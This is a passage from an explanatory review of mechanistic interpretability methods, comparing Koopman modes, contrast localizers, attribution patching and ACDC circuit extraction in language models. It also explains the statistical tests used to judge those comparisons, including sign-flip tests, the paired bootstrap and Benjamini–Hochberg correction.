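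Modes with reliable eigenvalues aren't necessarily useful. Dhor and Chen removed directions from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small during the indirect-object task and measured how much of the logit difference between the two names disappeared. They compared the modes that contributed most to the answer with the activations' principal components.

| Directions removed | 8 directions | 32 directions |
|---|---|---|
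| Koopman modes | 25% | 41% |
| Principal components | 60% | 67% |
| Random directions | at most 7% | at most 7% |

The modes matter more than random directions, but principal components do better and are simpler to compute. The choice of modes was also unstable. When Dhor and Chen selected the 16 most important modes from independent samples, the median agreement between the resulting spaces was only 0.29.

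Part of the explanation is that principal components are always perpendicular, while the modes of a fitted map usually aren't. Dhor and Chen proved that the two sets can't coincide when the modes aren't perpendicular. They suggest that principal components capture what one layer contains, while modes capture what passes through many layers. Consistent with this, the advantage of principal components in predicting later activations fell from 0.48 one layer ahead to 0.12 nine layers ahead, on a scale where the best possible prediction scores 1 point above a random one. But the advantage never reversed, so the experiment doesn't show that modes predict better, even many layers ahead.

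These results also raise a problem for the exam-subject study, which fitted one map to all the layers. In Dhor and Chen's three models, fitting a separate map to each layer reduced the error on new data by 16% to 39%. A single map averages over layers that do different things, so two subjects could have similar fingerprints even if the model processes them differently at one layer.

Dhor and Chen also compared models that differed only in their random starting weights. In all nine comparisons, the eigenvalues differed by more than the sampling noise. Comparisons of maps across conditions should likewise include a pair of conditions that shouldn't differ, rather than rely only on splitting the data in half.

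### Instructions that change later processing

A linear map fitted under one instruction can miss how the instruction affects the model's processing of the text that follows. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues studied this in *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), using OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They gave the models the same adjective with different instructions, such as to give its antonym or its comparative form. They call the activation at the last token of the instruction an instruction vector.

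They tested what these vectors do by replacing the instruction with a filler token, patching in the instruction vector from one or two layers, and measuring the change in the reciprocal rank of the right answer.

A linear probe identified the task from the instruction vectors with over 98% accuracy. But patching two layers together often helped more than the sum of patching each one alone. When the question was whether an animal can fly, layers 3 and 7 were one of the best combinations, although neither had much effect alone. This resembles the AND case in activation patching. The result also shows that a feature can be easy to read with a linear probe and still affect the output nonlinearly.

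The statistical test probably overstates how common this is, because Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested only the ten most effective combinations for each task. Reciprocal rank can also exaggerate combined effects, since moving from tenth to fifth place adds 0.1 while moving from second to first adds 0.5. But the researchers saw a similar pattern in the answer's logit, so the choice of measure can't fully explain it.

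To find out how the vectors act, they replaced the nonlinear steps in each run with linear ones that give the same result for that input. They could then write the output as a sum of contributions from paths that run from the input tokens through the attention heads. To keep the number of paths manageable, they followed each head only to the token it attended to most, and kept only the paths that placed the right answer among the top 100 tokens.

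For three of the tasks, the paths from the end of the instruction used nearly the same heads in layers 0 to 3 and different heads later. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the early layers build the instruction vector in much the same way for each task, and that the vector then selects the later pathway.

Fitting a separate linear map for each condition can reveal an interaction that a single map misses. For example, let z be +1 for one instruction and −1 for the other, let x represent the query, and suppose that a later layer outputs z × x. Fitting one map per instruction gives slopes of 1 and −1, which shows that the instruction changes how the query is processed. If both instructions come with the same queries, a single map fitted to all the data gives a slope of 0. Adding z as a second input doesn't help, because no weighted sum of z and x equals their product.

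The path analysis covers only the 1-billion-parameter models and includes no test of switching off the later heads. The tasks also require different answers, such as a colour or a comparative adjective, so some of the later heads may differ because they help produce different words, even if the instruction doesn't select a separate pathway.

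## Judging whether two tasks use different parts of a model

People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can struggle badly with language and still do arithmetic or work out what others are thinking. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for a similar division in language models. They borrowed the localizer, a contrast that brain researchers use to find such areas:

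1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words (the target) and 240 strings of 12 non-words (the control).
2. Save the residual stream after every layer. Each entry at each layer counts as one unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries has 131,072 units.
3. Score each unit by how much more strongly it responds to the target than to the control.
4. Take the top 1% of units, set them to zero and test the model on language tasks.
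5. Repeat the test with an equal number of randomly chosen units.

The score in step 3 is Welch's t:

t = (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

Here m is the unit's average absolute activation under a condition, s² is the variance of the absolute activation, and n is the number of texts. If the averages are 1.2 and 0.9, both variances are 1, and each condition has 240 texts, then t is 0.3/0.091, or about 3.3.

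In ten models, switching off the top 1% of units, the language units, did far more damage on language benchmarks than switching off random units. Mistral-7B still continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were off, but wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when the language units were off. The method worked less well for reasoning and for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The selected units mattered more than random ones in only three of the models for reasoning and four for theory of mind.

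### The outlier objection

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) offers another explanation for the language result. A few units in a language model have activations up to 20 times as large as those of others in the same layer, and rounding their values can ruin the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a localizer tends to select these units because their activations are so large. Setting them to zero would then break the model whether or not they have anything to do with language.

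The garbled text fits both explanations. Random units are also a weak control here, because a random 1% will usually miss the outliers. If a model had ten outliers, a random sample of that size would miss all of them about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

However, large activations alone don't raise a unit's t-value. If every activation in the example above were 20 times as large, the averages would be 24 and 18, and t would still be 3.3. An outlier makes the list only if it responds differently to sentences and non-words, though the difference can be small if it is consistent. Setting that outlier to zero removes 20 times as much activation as zeroing an ordinary unit with the same t-value.

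Outliers also do different things in different models. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that in five of eight models, outliers raise the scores of common words regardless of context. In two of the other three, removing them did not reduce accuracy. The objection is therefore probably stronger for some models than others. A researcher can test the objection by comparing the selected units with random units of similar size, or by replacing activations with values from a matched prompt instead of zero.

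### Theory of mind and arithmetic

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested the localizer on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. For theory of mind, they contrasted ten stories about a person's outdated belief with ten about an outdated photograph. For mathematics, they contrasted hard and easy arithmetic. They then switched off the top 1% of units, the 1% that responded least, or a random 1%.

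Switching off the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than switching off the controls on any benchmark. On one set of maths problems, switching off the least responsive units reduced performance significantly more than switching off the top ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, switching off the arithmetic units lowered scores more than switching off the theory-of-mind units.

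The small number of stories may be part of the reason. With ten texts per condition instead of 240, the unit in the earlier example would have a t-value of only 0.7, so chance would affect the ranking much more. The result is evidence against this version of the localizer, but it doesn't establish that the two abilities use the same units.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports a more positive result from eight versions of the theory-of-mind localizer in 20 models. It concludes that theory of mind shares causally relevant units with pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words). It used the least active units as its control. Jamaa and colleagues' maths result suggests that such units can matter a lot, so random units would be a useful second control.

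### Grammatical agreement

The localizer has done better on grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) applied it to the 67 grammatical rules in BLiMP, the collection of sentence pairs described earlier. For each rule, they contrasted grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used 500 pairs to choose the units and another 500 to measure accuracy.

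| Share of units switched off | Replacement value | Drop in accuracy, selected units | Drop in accuracy, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34% | 0.97% |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61% | 1.68% |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17% | 12.72% |
| 1% | Average activation | 7.88% | 5.82% |

Removing the selected units did more than five times as much damage as removing random ones when 0.5% of units were removed. At 5%, removing random units did 84% as much damage as removing the selected ones, so most of the damage came from how many units were lost, not which ones. A researcher who tested only 5%, without a random control, would have greatly overestimated the importance of the selected units.

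The average also hides large differences between models. At 1%, accuracy fell by 20.91% in Gemma and 12.72% in Mistral, but by an average of 3.9% in the other five models. In DeepSeek it fell by 0.76%, less than the average drop for random units.

To test whether outliers explained the selection, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical". If outliers topped every ranking, splitting this data in two would have produced similar lists from each part. The lists overlapped by 1.03%, about the level expected by chance, compared with 63% to 95% for the real contrasts. The same outliers therefore probably don't appear in every contrast, but some could still respond to real grammatical errors.

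The test with average activations does little to settle that question. The researchers replaced the activation of every selected unit with the same number, the average over all units in all layers. In five of the seven models, that average was almost zero, which is as unnatural for an outlier unit as zero itself. Replacing each unit's activation with its own average would have been a better test.

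The units selected for different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb ("the keys are") and determiner-noun ("these keys"), overlapped by 15% to 23%. They overlapped with the units for other grammatical rules by only 6% to 8%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category inside the models. But when they replaced a noun or verb with an unrelated one and kept the grammar correct, the units selected this way overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. Some of the overlap between kinds of agreement may therefore reflect a general response to an unexpected word. The researchers also didn't test whether switching off the units for one kind of agreement harms performance on another.

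### Choosing neurons by their effect

A localizer selects units that respond differently, even if the difference has no effect on the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. Each prompt has a partner with a different right answer, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The score of a neuron is

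(activation on the original − activation on the partner) × gradient

where the gradient is the change in the logit difference between the two answers per unit change in the activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the original and 1 on the partner, and the gradient is 0.2, the score is 0.4. Swapping in the partner's activation should therefore lower the logit difference by about 0.4.

Han and colleagues studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into four domains that use separate networks in the human brain. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, replaced their activations with those from the partner prompt, and measured accuracy on every other task.

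| Domain of the replaced neurons | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Drop in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Over all pairs of tasks, the drop averaged 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. This gap is much stronger evidence of separation than the localizer studies provide. Setting the neurons to zero gave similar results, so zeroing alone is unlikely to explain why Jamaa and colleagues found no separation. How they selected units is a more likely reason, although they also studied the residual stream rather than MLP neurons.

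As with the exam subjects, shared vocabulary within a domain could produce the same pattern. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which handles the vocabulary but scores no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. They found only the split between language and everything else. However, attribution scores for a task that a model can't do may be mostly noise, which weakens this evidence. They also controlled directly for similarity in meaning between the prompts, and the overlap between neurons still carried information about the domains.

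### Shared parts and shared function

Two tasks can also look separate on one measure and related on another. Hanna and colleagues found circuits for ten main tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the tasks were "formal", such as subject–verb agreement, and five were "functional", such as naming a country's capital. Each circuit was a set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance on its task.

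They measured the Jaccard overlap between the circuits' connections, as Tuomi did for lists of tokens. They also tested one task's circuit on another task and measured how much of the model's performance it recovered. The table gives the medians.

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

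Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for formal tasks overlapped hardly more with one another than with the circuits for functional tasks. But circuits performed somewhat better on tasks in their own group than on tasks in the other group. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster with no functional tasks.

Overlap gives every connection equal weight, but performance depends mostly on the important ones. Some of the overlap also has little to do with any particular task, since every circuit contained every MLP block. Hanna and colleagues therefore consider a circuit's performance on the other task a valid measure of similarity, but the share of performance recovered was low even between tasks in the same group.

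### Seventy-five circuits for one task

If the circuits found for two tasks share few connections, the tasks may use different mechanisms, or the search may have found two of many possible circuits for the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words were.

The task was to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from the same frequency band, and the bands ranged from rare to very common. A fifth condition sampled words in proportion to their frequency in the training text. The researchers matched the bands for word length and used only lowercase words, so that differences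 in length or capitalization couldn't explain the results.

Each circuit comes from ACDC, a method that starts with the whole network and tests its connections one at a time. To test a connection, ACDC replaces the value it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated words. If the output probabilities barely change, ACDC deletes the connection. Three extractions for each of five conditions in each of five Pythia models, each with a fresh sample of words, gave 75 circuits.

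The table compares the circuits' connections and their accuracy on new prompts.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

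In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different conditions overlapped by only 0.366, but two circuits from the same condition overlapped by 0.385, so the low overlap between conditions is weak evidence of different mechanisms. The difference was statistically reliable in every model, so word frequencies did influence which connections ACDC kept, but most of the variation came from repeating the extraction. The circuits also worked almost as well on the other conditions as on their own.

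Such variation can arise when a model has several routes to the same answer, as in the OR case described earlier. ACDC can delete one route without changing the output as long as it keeps another, and a small difference in the sample can determine which one it keeps.

In all models except the smallest, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the fully shared connections and the whole circuit. About 90% of the connections found in only one condition appeared in just one of that condition's three extractions. They also gave 0% accuracy when tested alone.

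### How strong the evidence for one mechanism is

Another of the study's tests is harder to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that adding each condition's unique connections to those shared by all conditions raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and 73 on the others. But 76 points is the whole accuracy gap between the shared connections and the full circuit, and they say elsewhere that unique connections contribute almost nothing. The added set therefore probably included connections shared with some of the other conditions, which would raise accuracy on those conditions too.

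The circuits also didn't transfer equally well in both directions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands scored 72% on the rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of what the common-word circuits used. A second task, choosing "is" or "are", supports this explanation, because the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

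They also swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, just as it did within a band. But this figure is for the layer where swapping worked best, which in several models was at or near the end of the network. By then the activation may contain little more than the answer, so the swap is weak evidence that earlier layers computed it in the same way.

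In every model, circuits kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to filling the deleted connections with values from corrupted prompts, because it disappeared when they used zeros and was not significant when they used averages. But the larger models could hardly do the task with zeros, and with averages the advantage in the three largest models was 5 to 7 points, which is larger but more variable. The bands may therefore use slightly different processing, although most of it is shared.

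### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

The way a researcher tests circuits can hide differences between them. Suppose head A sends its output to components B, C and D, but the circuit includes only the connection from A to B. In an edge-level test, B receives A's clean output, while C and D receive its corrupted output. In a source-level test, all three receive the clean output, because A belongs to the circuit. The source-level test therefore includes two connections that are not in the circuit.

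Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the fully shared connections at both edge level and source level. Depending on the model, accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% at edge level and from 51% to 99% at source level. In Pythia-1.4B the difference was 85 percentage points. Source-level tests can also make different circuits look identical. If one circuit contains only the connection from A to B and another contains only the connection from A to C, a source-level test runs the same network for both.

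### A control with two mechanisms

When circuits transfer well between tasks, the tasks may use the same mechanism, or the tests may be unable to detect a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token indicated which rule to use. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and look up the answer in a table it had memorised.

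Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of them, switching off the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not lookup, while switching off the MLP blocks damaged lookup but not copying. The researchers therefore knew before extracting any circuits that these six models used different components for the two rules.

Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Circuit size alone would produce an overlap of about 0.141. Circuits were 99.9% accurate on their own rule and 57.7% accurate on the other. Guessing would be about 50% accurate, since the test compared only the two rules' answers.

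The tests can therefore detect a large difference. But separating attention heads from MLP blocks is an easy case, and a language model might use two mechanisms that share most of their components. ACDC also keeps or removes each connection at all token positions at once, so it would miss the difference between two tasks that use the same connections at different positions.

### Setting up the comparison

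Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model uses different mechanisms for addition and subtraction. They would first extract several circuits for each task from separate samples of prompts. If pairs of addition circuits have an average overlap of 0.60, an overlap of 0.25 between addition and subtraction circuits would be a reason to suspect different mechanisms, but an overlap of 0.58 would not.

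The next step is to run every circuit at the edge level on new prompts from both tasks. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Circuit | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 90% | 63% |
| Subtraction | 88% | 66% |

Dividing a circuit's score on a task by the score of that task's own circuit corrects for the task's difficulty. The addition circuit scores 27 points lower on subtraction than on addition, but this doesn't show that it is specialised, because subtraction is harder and even the subtraction circuit scores only 66% on it. After the correction, the addition circuit achieves 95% (63/66) of the subtraction circuit's score on subtraction, and the subtraction circuit achieves 98% (88/90) of the addition circuit's score on addition. If the circuits differ greatly in size, the researcher should also compare them at equal size, because a larger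 circuit may transfer well only because it contains more of the network.

If the circuits transfer well, the researcher needs a control like the two-rule task to check that the method could have found a difference. If they transfer poorly, comparing two samples of the same task shows how much accuracy drops even when the mechanism stays the same.

### Paired tests

To judge whether a small advantage could be due to chance, it helps to compare results in pairs, such as a circuit's accuracy on its own task and on the other task. A sign-flip test works as follows:

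1. Subtract one result from the other in each pair, and average the differences.
2. If the conditions don't matter, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. Recalculate the average for every possible combination of signs.
3. The p-value is the share of combinations with an average at least as large as the observed one.

In the "is" or "are" task, the advantage on a circuit's own frequency band averaged 1.8, 0.2, 1.9, 0.8 and 1.1 percentage points in the five models, or about 1.2 points overall. All five are positive, so only one of the 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of signs gives an average this large, and p = 1/32, or about 0.03. This suggests a small real advantage, but the models share training text and test prompts, so their results aren't independent and the true uncertainty is greater.

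Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each model separately. Circuits from the same extraction round shared data, so they shuffled the labels of the three bands only within each round. Three labels can be ordered in 6 ways, so three rounds give 6³ = 216 combinations. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/216, or 0.0046, which only Pythia-410M reached.

Too few extractions can make a significant result impossible. A sign-flip test on three pairs has only eight combinations of signs, so its smallest possible p-value is 0.125. The minimum falls to 0.031 with five pairs and 0.008 with seven.

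A paired bootstrap estimates the size of the difference instead. The researcher draws pairs at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, then calculates the average difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages gives a confidence interval. Each pair stays together because drawing the two conditions separately would lose the benefit of matching. The interval isn't reliable with only a few pairs.

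### Correcting for the number of units

A researcher who tests many units will find some differences by chance. With 131,072 units and a threshold of p < 0.05, about 6,550 would pass even if none distinguished the two conditions. Taking the top 1% doesn't avoid this problem, because it selects 1,310 units whether or not any of them responds to the contrast.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries:

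1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth value with 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the value is no higher than this limit, and accept that result and all those before it.

With five tests, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.035, 0.2 and 0.6, the first two pass. The third would have passed without the correction. If the tests are independent, or have some kinds of positive dependence, the procedure keeps the expected share of false results among those accepted at or below 5%.

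The same correction applies when testing a few models as well as thousands of units. Pythia-410M had the smallest p-value of the five models, 1/216, which becomes 5/216, or 0.023, after correction. Only its advantage remained significant.

Even after correction, the top-ranked units will usually show smaller differences on new prompts, because they ranked high partly by luck. To avoid this bias, researchers should choose units on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did.
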